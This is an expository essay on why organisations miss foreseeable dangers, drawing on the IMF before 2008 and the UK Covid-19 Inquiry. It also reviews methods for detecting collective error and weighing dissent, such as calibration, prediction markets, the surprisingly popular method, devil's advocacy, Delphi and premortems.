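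Incentives explain the IMF's failure to prepare for the 2008 crisis at least as much as groupthink does. Staff noticed that colleagues who agreed with the prevailing view were not penalised when it proved wrong, which gave them a reason to conform. A 1995 report on the Fund's work in Mexico had already found that its culture discouraged frank discussion of risks, and reviews in 1999, 2001 and 2005 criticised its neglect of finance or its isolated departments. The incentives also seem to have been hard to change. The Japan Times' *Airing IMF's dirty laundry* (2016) describes a later evaluation of the Fund's work in the euro area, where staff sometimes noticed booming credit and large deficits but played them down, partly because they thought Europe was different.

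The staff blamed missing data as well. Banks had moved risks off their balance sheets, and supervisors would not share what they knew about the largest institutions. Many board members agreed that this had hampered the Fund. The evaluators thought it was secondary, because the Fund had ignored or misread available figures on credit and household debt. In April 2008, without gaining access to any new data, it estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. The Fund could have justifiably told members that, because data were missing, nobody knew where the mortgage risks lay, but it told them that those risks were widely and safely spread.

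### Britain's plan for influenza

Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for one. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry, which can compel evidence.

The British government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, after a mild swine flu pandemic. Planners meant it to be adaptable to other diseases but based it on influenza, assuming that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5 per cent of those people would die. For Britain's 2020 population of 67 million, that meant up to 837,500 deaths (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025). The strategy's aim was to "cope with" up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Planners therefore saw preparedness as the ability to manage a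 very large number of deaths, and gave little thought to preventing them by stopping the disease from spreading. Three successive health secretaries were responsible for the strategy before Covid-19, but none of them updated it, and the government virtually abandoned it when the pandemic arrived.

Officials had good reason to put influenza first. The 1918 pandemic killed about 228,000 people in Britain, and two more influenza pandemics followed in the next fifty years. Officials estimated the chance of another at 3 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over a decade. Hallett accepts that influenza was and still is the greatest predictable risk of this kind, but she criticises the government for planning as if no other disease could cause a pandemic.

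### The gap between two scenarios

For each type of danger, officials wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario", which was supposed to be severe but plausible. The 2019 national risk assessment had two for infectious diseases.

| | Influenza pandemic (scenario) | Other new disease (scenario) | Covid-19 (official figures to 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 820,000 | 200 | more than 225,000 |
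| Other people harmed or infected | 32.8 million | 2,000 | about 22 million |

Covid-19 would have killed many more people without lockdowns and vaccines, so in scale it belonged with influenza. The figure of 200 came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease, which infected about 8,100 people worldwide, four of them in Britain. SARS was unusually easy to contain because few people carried it without symptoms, so health workers could find and isolate the infected. The planners had therefore prepared for a disease that they assumed nobody could stop and for one that would stay small. They had no scenario for a potential pandemic that a government could slow through testing, contact tracing and isolation.

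The experts behind the second scenario, the government's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, had been more careful. In 2013 they judged that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge, but added that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". Officials still needed a number for the risk assessment, so they took one from SARS. Anyone who read only the finished assessment would not have known that the committee had declined to give an estimate. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, had recorded in 2010 people's concern that readers might mistake worst-case scenarios for predictions.

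The mistake spread because the other three governments in the UK copied the British assessment, so all four seemed to agree about the risk when only one had assessed it. Scotland produced its own version by replacing the British population figures with Scottish ones. Wales relied on the British assessment, and Northern Ireland largely followed it.

The risk assessments also repeatedly mentioned a national plan for dealing with SARS. Hallett asked for this plan but never received it, and is not satisfied that it existed. The inquiry found only an interim plan from 2003, written by one health agency for use alongside other bodies' plans, and an internal document about MERS. A reader of the assessments would have assumed that someone else had prepared for SARS.

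Hallett concludes that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, rejecting several witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", a disaster so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. MERS, another disease caused by a coronavirus, appeared in 2012, and in 2015 a single traveller started an outbreak in South Korean hospitals. Hindsight may have influenced her conclusion, since neither SARS nor MERS had killed a thousand people by 2019. But her conclusion doesn't depend on anyone having been able to predict Covid-19. The government already had the advisory committee's warning, which supported planning for a wide range of outcomes instead of a single low figure.

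### What the exercises showed

In February 2016, British officials even rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, which simulated the arrival of MERS. Participants saw the need for a system to track infected people's contacts and for a plan that compared quarantine with self-isolation. Four years later, Britain still could not trace contacts on a large scale. This counts against the idea that planners could not imagine such a disease, since some had imagined it and written down what was missing, but the national strategy did not change.

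In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. By June 2020, the government had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations, partly because officials had paused some of the work so they could prepare for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

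Exercise Cygnus showed that Britain was not ready even for the influenza pandemic it had planned for, which complicates the claim that it prepared for the wrong pandemic. Shortages of money and staff time explain much of this. In 2018, Northern Ireland's health department recorded the risk that poor planning might leave health and social care unable to cope with an emergency, but it told the inquiry that it had lacked the resources to do more. Officials who record a danger but lack the means to reduce it have not misunderstood their situation, although ministers who believe their assurances may have.

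### Who asked the experts, and what they asked

Hallett also blames groupthink, which she says often undermined the advice ministers received. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, had used the same word when she told a parliamentary committee that infectious-disease experts had not really believed another SARS would reach Britain from Asia. Her testimony is evidence that the experts shared a false belief, but not that doubters kept quiet to preserve unity.

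The way the government used its experts is at least as good an explanation. The health department appointed its own advisory committees, whose members came mostly from medicine and biology, and largely decided what to ask them. An expert asked how many people an influenza pandemic might kill can answer correctly without telling the government anything about coronaviruses or how closing schools would affect children. Hallett found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent and faced too little outside challenge. Ministers, who often had no training in emergencies, heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question it closely enough. Her recommendations included red teams.

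These faults would produce narrow advice even if every adviser thought independently and spoke candidly. Encouraging advisers to speak up would do little good unless someone also broadened the questions they were asked and the range of experts chosen.

### The first weeks of 2020

Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covers the four governments' decisions during the pandemic. She judged that they did too little, too late, and called February 2020 a lost month. The health department had wrongly assured the rest of the government that it was well prepared, which made the danger seem less urgent. In her view, scientific advisers worked quickly and well, but ministers had not told them clearly what the government was trying to achieve. Some decision-makers also delayed restrictions because they thought people would soon tire of them, an idea with no basis in behavioural science.

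The government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March. Hallett cites modelling which suggests that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, nearly half the total. The exact figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but the delay certainly led to more deaths. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week. Hallett also thinks that milder measures, taken early enough, might have made a full lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, but this is harder to establish.

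She found that the prime minister's office in 2020 had a toxic and chaotic culture in which the loudest people prevailed and colleagues, particularly women, went unheard. This does not resemble the friendly, united group that worried Janis. People may have kept useful doubts to themselves there too, but intimidation is a more likely reason than loyalty.

### What these bodies could reasonably have done

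The simplest defence of both bodies is that hardly anyone did better. Officials from member countries told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that the Fund had been no worse than others at foreseeing the crisis. IMF staff pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed it too. They added that the people the evaluators praised for their foresight were mostly economists with doctorates from American and British universities, much like the Fund's own staff. This weakens the argument that a more varied staff would have foreseen the crisis, though there may be other good reasons to hire one.

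The evaluators wanted the Fund to err more often on the side of stressing danger. The staff replied that this would lead to routine lists of risks and more false alarms, until members stopped listening. The staff had a point, since some governments already complained that the Fund gave them a "laundry list" of risks without saying which ones mattered.

British officials made a similar argument about pandemics. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments, told the inquiry that no government could plan for everything. Her unit lacked the staff to write many scenarios, so it aimed to build general capabilities and adapt them. Hallett agrees that nobody can foresee every emergency.

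These are good answers to the charge that the two bodies failed to predict what happened, but they are a much weaker defence of the reassurance that both gave. The Fund's own experts had written in 2006 that the effects of spreading mortgage risk around the financial system were largely unknown, and Britain's advisory committee had said much the same about new diseases. Both bodies could easily have passed on that uncertainty.

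Hammond's preference for general capabilities is reasonable too, but the choice of scenario affects which capabilities seem worth paying for. Influenza usually spreads so quickly that tracing contacts does little to stop it. A large tracing system would therefore have looked like a waste of money to anyone planning only for influenza, and unnecessary to anyone expecting 2,000 cases of something like SARS. South Korea built up its testing and tracing after its MERS outbreak and used them to good effect in 2020, which makes it hard to argue that such preparation was impossible. But South Korea had just had 38 deaths from MERS, so its government would have found the spending easier to justify than a British minister who had seen only a handful of cases.

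## How could such a failure be detected before events expose it?

A group that looks for its own blind spots has to use the same meetings, reports and habits of thought that may have produced them. NASA's managers reviewed the O-rings before every flight, and each review made the damage look more normal. Groups can reduce this problem by studying how they reason, or by using tests that don't depend on how good they think their judgement is. But the evidence for most of these tests is modest, and even a good one will raise many false alarms.

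### How a group can learn about its own vices

Schwengerer (2023), in *Collective vice and collective self-knowledge*, argues that groups can discover their own epistemic vices. He takes this term from the philosopher Quassim Cassam, who uses it for traits, attitudes and ways of thinking, such as closed-mindedness and wishful thinking, that systematically get in the way of knowledge and reflect badly on whoever has them. Blindness isn't an epistemic vice because it doesn't reflect badly on the person who has it.

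People can say what year they believe it is without consulting any evidence, but they need evidence to find out whether they are open-minded. They can get it from their past behaviour and from imagination. The philosopher Krista Lawlor describes a woman who works out whether she wants another child by imagining life with one and noticing how she reacts. Schwengerer thinks a group can do something similar by discussing imaginary cases. A small investment firm might ask what it would do if a rival published forecasts that contradicted its own. If members would dismiss the rival in most such cases, the firm has good evidence that it is closed-minded. A group can also check for wishful thinking by changing what is at stake in the imagined case. The water company's directors could ask whether they would still consider the well safe if they had no contract to sign.

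The weakness is that members may describe how they would like to behave rather than how they actually behave. Schwengerer also accepts Cassam's point that some vices are "stealthy". A closed-minded group, for example, is closed to the possibility that it is closed-minded. He replies that relying entirely on outsiders would be worse, because they can be mistaken or can lie to manipulate the group. His argument shows that self-knowledge is possible and useful, but not how often groups achieve it.

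The exercise would be more informative if members wrote down in advance what would change their minds, and somebody later checked whether it did. In 1984, NASA's managers could have promised in writing to stop flying if an O-ring eroded by more than the predicted maximum. If they had, they would have had to explain why they kept flying in 1985 after one eroded by almost twice that much.

### Asking people separately

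An easy test is to collect everyone's estimate in confidence before a discussion, then compare the estimates with one another and with the group's public position. This measures how much people disagree and how much of their disagreement they keep to themselves.

Organisations can badly misjudge how much their experts disagree. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much they expected expert judgements to vary, and the median answer was 10 per cent. According to strategy+business's *How noisy is your company*, when two of the three had an insurance company's underwriters price identical policies, the median difference was 55 per cent, and it was 43 per cent for claims adjusters valuing identical claims. Two underwriters seldom price the same policy in ordinary work, so nobody has a reason to notice the difference.

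James Westphal and Michael Bednar looked for hidden doubts on corporate boards by surveying outside directors, who do not work for the company, at more than 200 medium-sized American firms (*Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, 2005). When a firm was doing badly, these directors tended to keep their concerns to themselves if nobody else on the board had voiced any, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Boards were then less likely to change a failing strategy. *Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* proposes that stock analysts behave similarly, keeping their reservations private when they praise companies that buy back their own shares.

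Confidential estimates can't reveal an error that everyone sincerely shares. In a hidden profile, each member privately prefers the wrong option, so a secret ballot would only confirm it. Most American analysts would probably have said in private that Iraq had chemical weapons, as they did in public. The method also depends on people trusting that their answers are confidential, which is difficult in a committee of five where the chair can guess who wrote what.

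### Keeping score

A group can also check its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If it calls a hundred events 90 per cent likely, about ninety should happen.

People need a reason to state their probabilities honestly. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) used a scoring rule that provides one. Someone who states confidence p in an answer scores 25 − 100(1 − p)² if it is right and 25 − 100p² if it is wrong. A person who will be right 70 per cent of the time averages 4 points by saying so. If she overstates her confidence as 90 per cent or understates it as 50 per cent, she averages zero.

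Forecasting tournaments can help an organisation detect a blind spot, because it can put its own questions to outsiders with good records and investigate any large difference between their forecasts and its own. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. From 2011, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their forecasters became more accurate when they had brief training in probability, worked in teams, or joined a team made up of the best performers.

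A group with a good forecasting record can still make a disastrous mistake. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident. But suppose an Israeli analyst had put the chance of a Hamas invasion at 0.1 per cent every day from the end of the 2021 war until 7 October 2023. Over about 870 days, that adds up to 0.87 expected invasions, and there was one. Her forecasts would have been useless despite their excellent calibration, because they were no higher on the day of the attack than on any other. A review of a group's forecasts should therefore also check whether its probabilities change when its evidence does.

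Calibration records also take time to build. If a well-calibrated group makes 20 forecasts at 90 per cent confidence, there is still about a 13 per cent chance that four or more will be wrong. An organisation that makes one major decision a decade can test its analysts on smaller questions, but skill at those may not carry over.

### Letting people bet

Prediction markets give people who doubt the consensus a reason to reveal it, because they profit if they are right. Anna Dreber and colleagues tested such markets in a 2015 study by having psychologists trade on whether published findings would replicate. For 41 findings with completed replications, market prices predicted the outcome correctly 71 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a survey of the participants before trading. Only 16 replicated, so someone who bet against all 41 would have been right 61 per cent of the time.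 In a later analysis of 103 replications, markets were right in 73 per cent of cases, but surveys did almost as well.

These results suggest that researchers had useful doubts about findings their journals had published as sound. Surveys capture much of the same information as trading, so asking people what they think may matter more than letting them trade.

Prediction markets need enough traders. Boston University's *The wisdom of the crowd and prediction markets* describes research on sports betting in which a method for improving on the market's forecasts worked if there were enough participants. Traders can also share a mistake, as they did in 2003, when those on the exchange Tradesports thought weapons of mass destruction would probably be found in Iraq. Hardly any of them could have had independent evidence, so the price mostly reflected what governments and newspapers had said.

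A market also needs a question that will have a clear answer by a set date. The water company's chemist could have made money by betting that the well would close before winter, and the change in price might have alerted the planners. But someone would first have had to think of opening such a market, and the planners had no reason to.

### Following a warning upwards

An auditor can test whether information reaches decision-makers by tracing past warnings. The auditor picks some concerns that junior staff recorded in the past year, follows each one through the organisation, and notes where it stopped or lost its caveats. They then ask the decision-makers what they know about it. At the water company, this would have uncovered the unread file in an afternoon.

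Small losses at each level compound. If serious concerns must pass through four managers and each passes on 80 per cent of those they hear, only 41 per cent reach the top (0.8⁴), although every manager can truthfully say that they pass on most of what they hear.

The evidence that lost warnings matter comes from inquiries into disasters such as the Challenger accident and the Hamas attack. Investigators worked backwards from a known outcome, so their findings don't show how often ordinary warnings get lost, or how often losing them matters. An auditor can avoid hindsight bias by sampling warnings at random before anyone knows which are right. However, there seems to be no good experimental evidence that such audits prevent disasters.

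The method also misses warnings that nobody wrote down, and it doesn't detect when decision-makers heard a warning but misjudged it. Lawrence Mulloy listened to the engineers' case about cold O-rings for much of an evening, so an audit would have shown that the warning reached him.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec and colleagues propose a way to find the right answer even when most of a group is wrong. They ask people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. They then pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

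Suppose a company asks its staff whether a well will stay safe for ten years. Sixty-five per cent answer yes, but on average the staff expect 75 per cent to say yes. "No" gets 35 per cent when the staff expected 25, so the method's answer is "no".

The reasoning is that people who know about the nitrate also know the usual reasons for thinking the well safe, and expect many others to rely on those reasons. People who have not heard about the nitrate expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Suppose 90 per cent of staff would say the well is safe if it were, and 65 per cent would say so if it were not, and everyone knows these figures but not whether the well is safe. Their predictions of the share who will say it is safe will fall between 65 and 90 per cent. If the well is unsafe, the actual share will be 65 per cent, lower than the average prediction.

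Votes and confidence alone aren't always enough to identify the right answer, even when everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues show this with models of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 67% | 67% |
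| Confidence of those answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share answering yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no (correct) | yes (correct) |

The first three rows are identical, so no formula that uses only those figures could answer both questions correctly.

In tests with real people on 490 questions, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48 per cent fewer on state capitals and 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge. Majorities can do badly because a vote in effect counts shared knowledge once for each voter. Art professionals, for example, all knew that expensive works are rare. When they were shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority was right only 10 per cent of the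 time.

### Where the method fails

Groups usually need help with questions that nobody can answer yet, unlike questions about state capitals. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method on future events.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
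| 216 American football games | all the students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 American football games | students who did best on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 American elections | all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 American elections | those who did best on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | a knowledgeable group, recruited mainly from online forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

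The gains are small enough that chance could explain them, and forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the method every time. The results also depended on how the researchers identified experts. Among people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method got 71.8 per cent of elections right, compared with 77.3 per cent for the majority.

Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, note that the method is guaranteed to work only for questions with two possible answers. They had 199 people in Singapore estimate which of four price ranges pieces of digital art fell into. When they adapted the method to sort 20 pieces into cheap and expensive, it was right about 10, no better than chance. In 16 of the 20 cases, the gap between what people believed and what they expected others to believe was not statistically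 significant.

The method exploits the fact that, as Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. It can therefore also fail if nobody has the crucial evidence, because there is no informed minority to find. Chen and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can fail if everyone relies on the same few news sources. A minority may also be sure of something false. If 10 per cent of people believe in a hoax and the average prediction is that 5 per cent do, the method endorses the hoax.

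The method also relies on people having a fairly accurate idea of how others would answer, which they lack in groups with pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 65 per cent of staff support a sound plan, but people expect 75 per cent to because the doubters have kept quiet. The method rejects the plan, just as it rejected the unsafe well. In a group where people hide their doubts, a surprisingly popular "no" may therefore show only that there are more doubters than people thought. That is weak support for the doubters' answer, though still a good reason to ask them for their evidence.

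### How many alarms would be false

All these tests share a further difficulty, which is that most settled assessments are not badly wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of them are, and investigators would find suppressed dissent in 80 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a fairly good test. Out of 1,000 assessments:

| | Suppressed dissent found | None found | Total |
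|---|---|---|---|
| Badly wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 assessments with suppressed dissent, 40, or about 17 per cent, are badly wrong. Finding suppressed dissent therefore more than triples the estimated risk of serious error, but the assessment is still probably sound. Finding none lowers the estimate to 1.3 per cent, but ten of the assessments without suppressed dissent would still be badly wrong.

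A second warning sign helps if it is independent of the first. Each sign in this example is four times as common in bad assessments as in good ones, so it multiplies the odds of a serious error by four. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 4 to 19 after one sign and 16 to 19 after two, a probability of 46 per cent. But a domineering leader could cause both suppressed dissent and lost warnings, so two signs will often raise the odds by less than this.

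Even a 17 per cent risk of serious error can justify a thorough review. Suppose a review costs £50,000 and would prevent half of all serious errors, each of which costs £1 million. Reviewing an ordinary assessment would save £25,000 on average, less than the review costs. Reviewing one with suppressed dissent would save about £87,000. A group can use these tests to decide what to check again, but should not abandon a conclusion because of one bad result.

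Nobody knows the real percentages for most organisations. To estimate them, researchers would have to run the same tests on many decisions, including ones that later succeeded, before the outcomes were known.

### One person against the group

Suppose the chemist does tell the planners about the nitrate, and they reply that the well is fine. She now has to decide how much to trust her own judgement.

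The philosopher David Christensen gives an example that supports deferring to others. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that they owe $43 each, and the other gets $45. Neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, so each should become much less confident in her answer. If ten friends had separately arrived at $45, the one who got $43 should conclude that she was almost certainly wrong.

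The economist Robert Aumann proved a more general result in 1976. If two people start with the same prior probabilities, reason perfectly, and have common knowledge of each other's current probability for an event, those probabilities must be equal. This is because each would treat the other's opinion as a sign of evidence they lack.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) analyses experts who publish their probabilities and revise them until they agree. To learn properly from a disagreement, people need to know how far their evidence overlaps. Suppose two engineers are looking for a leak that initially has a 0.4 probability of being in an old water main. One has ruled out other places with a combined probability of 0.2, so she puts the chance that it is in the main at 0.4/0.8, or 0.50. The other has ruled out places with a combined probability of 0.1, so he puts it at 0.4/0.9, or 0.44.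 If they know they searched different places, both should move to 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, which is higher than either estimate. If he searched only places she had already checked, both should settle on 0.50.

Aumann's theorem does not require the chemist to give in, because real people don't share all their assumptions or reason perfectly. It does suggest that she should take disagreement seriously, which people often fail to do. In an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants gave too little weight to other people's guesses because they underestimated how accurate those guesses were.

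### Reasons not to defer

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that people who defer to others can ignore the evidence that started the argument. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2. One person reads it correctly and says 0.2, while an equally able colleague misreads it and says 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, which the original evidence doesn't support. Kelly originally thought the person who had read the evidence correctly could largely ignore the disagreement. He later accepted that other people's opinions are evidence too, but held that they must be weighed with the rest. His argument is sound, but it helps the chemist little in practice, because people who misread the evidence also think they have read it correctly.

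In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that whether to trust a consensus depends on the incentives behind it, which are easier for an outsider to check. An amateur should not expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots an obvious mispricing can profit by correcting it. Other institutions lack such a mechanism. The people in charge may gain nothing by being right, they may be unable to tell which advisers to believe, or everyone may be stuck with a bad arrangement that nobody can change alone. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. Its governors would not get rich by changing course, and he was siding with some professional economists against others, which is easier than outdoing the whole profession.

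Anyone can invent a story about bad incentives to explain why experts reject their theory. Yudkowsky recognises this danger, and advises people to test their judgement by making bets and admitting mistakes. His argument explains why a consensus might be unreliable, but it doesn't show that any particular critic is right.

### What should change the balance

Both sides are partly right. The planners' rejection of the warning is evidence against it only to the extent that they would have accepted it if it were true. Suppose the chemist's own data give a 50% chance that the well will have to close.

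| | Planners who check carefully | Planners who dismiss nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that they reject a true warning | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that they reject a false warning | 90% | 95% |
| Probability that she is right after they reject hers | 18% | 49% |

If the planners check warnings carefully and still reject hers, she should think she is probably wrong. But a rejection from planners who dismiss nearly everything is almost no evidence, so she should believe roughly what her data supported before she asked. Bad incentives matter because they make a group more likely to reject a true warning. Even so, a careless rejection is no reason for her to become more confident. If her data gave her only a 5 per cent chance of being right, that chance would still be about 5 per cent after the planners dismissed her warning.

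She should therefore find out whether the planners looked at her figures, whether they would lose anything by agreeing with her, and how they treated earlier warnings that proved correct. She should also ask how many of them reached their view separately, since the agreement of ten people who all read the same consultant's report may be little more evidence than one person's opinion. If they can point to a specific error in her measurements, she should give their answer much more weight.

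A member who warns that her group is wrong also needs to check her own judgment. A record of her past warnings, including the false ones, would show how often she has been right. Accurately describing what her colleagues think would also be a good sign. Schroeder and colleagues (2025) argue that people who predict others' answers well tend to be more accurate themselves, which makes this a useful clue when nobody yet knows the truth.

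These questions help to separate two dissenters who might have sounded equally confident. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist, argued from 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS. Other scientists examined his arguments and answered them in detail, and drugs that attack the virus kept patients alive. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa took such doubts seriously, and his government delayed providing the drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. By contrast, when Sergeant V warned about Hamas, an officer replied that the warning sounded imaginary but did not identify any mistake in V's evidence, which gave V little reason to back down.

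A dissenter can also act without being sure. If the chemist thinks she has only an 18 per cent chance of being right, she should not ask the company to abandon the well. But if new samples cost £2,000 and signing the wrong contract would cost £1 million, she should insist on the samples, and the planners should pay for them even if they still think she is wrong.

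## Do appointed critics and outside reviewers correct the failure?

Many organisations bring in outsiders, change how meetings run, or appoint someone to argue against a settled view, rather than leave it to a worried member to challenge it. These safeguards address different causes of failure, so one may work where another does not.

| Safeguard | What it changes | The failure it might correct |
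|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate, red team | the arguments the group hears | nobody makes the case against the favoured option |
| Delphi method, leader speaks last | the order in which people speak | members copy the leader or one another |
| Premortem | confidence in a plan | members overlook ways it could fail |
| Independent reviewer, protected reporting | who can reopen a decision | people who know of a danger cannot do anything about it |

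### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred option, whatever she privately thinks. Pope Sixtus V created the original post in the late sixteenth century to have an official argue against candidates for sainthood (Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*).

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis covered experiments comparing people who received only an expert's recommendation with people who also received a devil's advocate's critique of it. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that those who received the critique made better judgements. Some experiments also tested dialectical inquiry, in which a second adviser builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report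 that both techniques had done better than expert advice alone. Criticism therefore seems to improve judgement, at least on laboratory tasks.

Sincere criticism seems to be better still. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, in which each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others also favoured low compensation. Depending on the version, a further person, B, agreed with them, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments for high compensation were identical in both cases, but the devil's advocate mainly prompted participants to think of more support for their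 original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured how many solutions people proposed and how good they were. Sincere dissent did better than a devil's advocate, whether or not people knew the advocate's real opinion. In another experiment, with 201 employees and managers, some groups of three began with a real disagreement and others had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better at stopping groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

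Treating sincere and assigned dissent differently is partly rational. Suppose a sincere colleague objects to 60 per cent of bad plans and 15 per cent of good ones. Her objection multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by four, even before she gives her reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the objection alone provides no evidence, and listeners can learn only from the arguments. But this doesn't explain why Nemeth's participants became more attached to their own view.

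An organisation can find out who already disagrees, even though it cannot order people to disagree sincerely. The water company would learn more by inviting the chemist to the board meeting than by asking a planner to pretend to doubt the well.

### Changing who speaks first

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give their estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They can learn from one another without knowing which answer came from the most senior person.

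Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people's separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and equal in two. This is better evidence than most of these safeguards have, but many of the studies tested students on general-knowledge questions instead of experts making forecasts. Agreement in the final round is weak evidence that the answer is right, because people may simply have moved towards the average.

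There is much less direct evidence for having the leader speak last. The groupthink experiments support it indirectly, because directive leaders narrowed discussion. Speaking last can't help much when everyone already knows what the leader wants, as Schlesinger did before the Bay of Pigs.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommends that before a project begins, its team assume it has failed and suggest plausible reasons why. This gives people an acceptable way to express doubts. The water company's directors would imagine it was October and their largest well had closed, and one of them might then ask to see the nitrate figures.

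Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. This overstates the result, because the researchers analysed people's explanations but did not test whether they were correct.

Collins, in *The premortem*, describes a later test that Klein helped run, in which 178 students assessed a plan for an H1N1 influenza lockdown in one of five ways. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

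Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and this test could not show whether they were. A premortem is easy enough to be worth trying, but there is little evidence that it prevents failures.

### Procedures for intelligence analysts

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for checking one's reasoning, such as listing the assumptions behind a conclusion or comparing rival explanations against each piece of evidence. American intelligence agencies used them more after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the error about Iraq. Artner, Girven and Bruce report in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agencies did not systematically evaluate whether the techniques worked. In their small review of intelligence papers, the minority that used the techniques covered a broader range of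 outcomes than the rest. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the techniques help, because analysts may choose them for broader questions, and considering more outcomes does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate.

In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested whether Analysis of Competing Hypotheses makes analysts more accurate. The technique, which had been in training manuals for years, has analysts concentrate on evidence against each explanation. Analysts who had just learned it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not. However, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts cut the typical error by 61 per cent. A single experiment can't discredit every such technique.

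Structured techniques also help only if analysts use them, and in a survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, a third said they never did. Analysts who were trained in the techniques used them more, as did those who thought them valuable. Time pressure made no significant difference.

### What Israel's devil's advocate warned of

The devil's-advocate unit that Israeli military intelligence set up after the 1973 war has sometimes been right when others were wrong. In the 2006 Lebanon war, a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli warship whose defences were off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such weapons. The unit had argued that Hezbollah did have them, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*.

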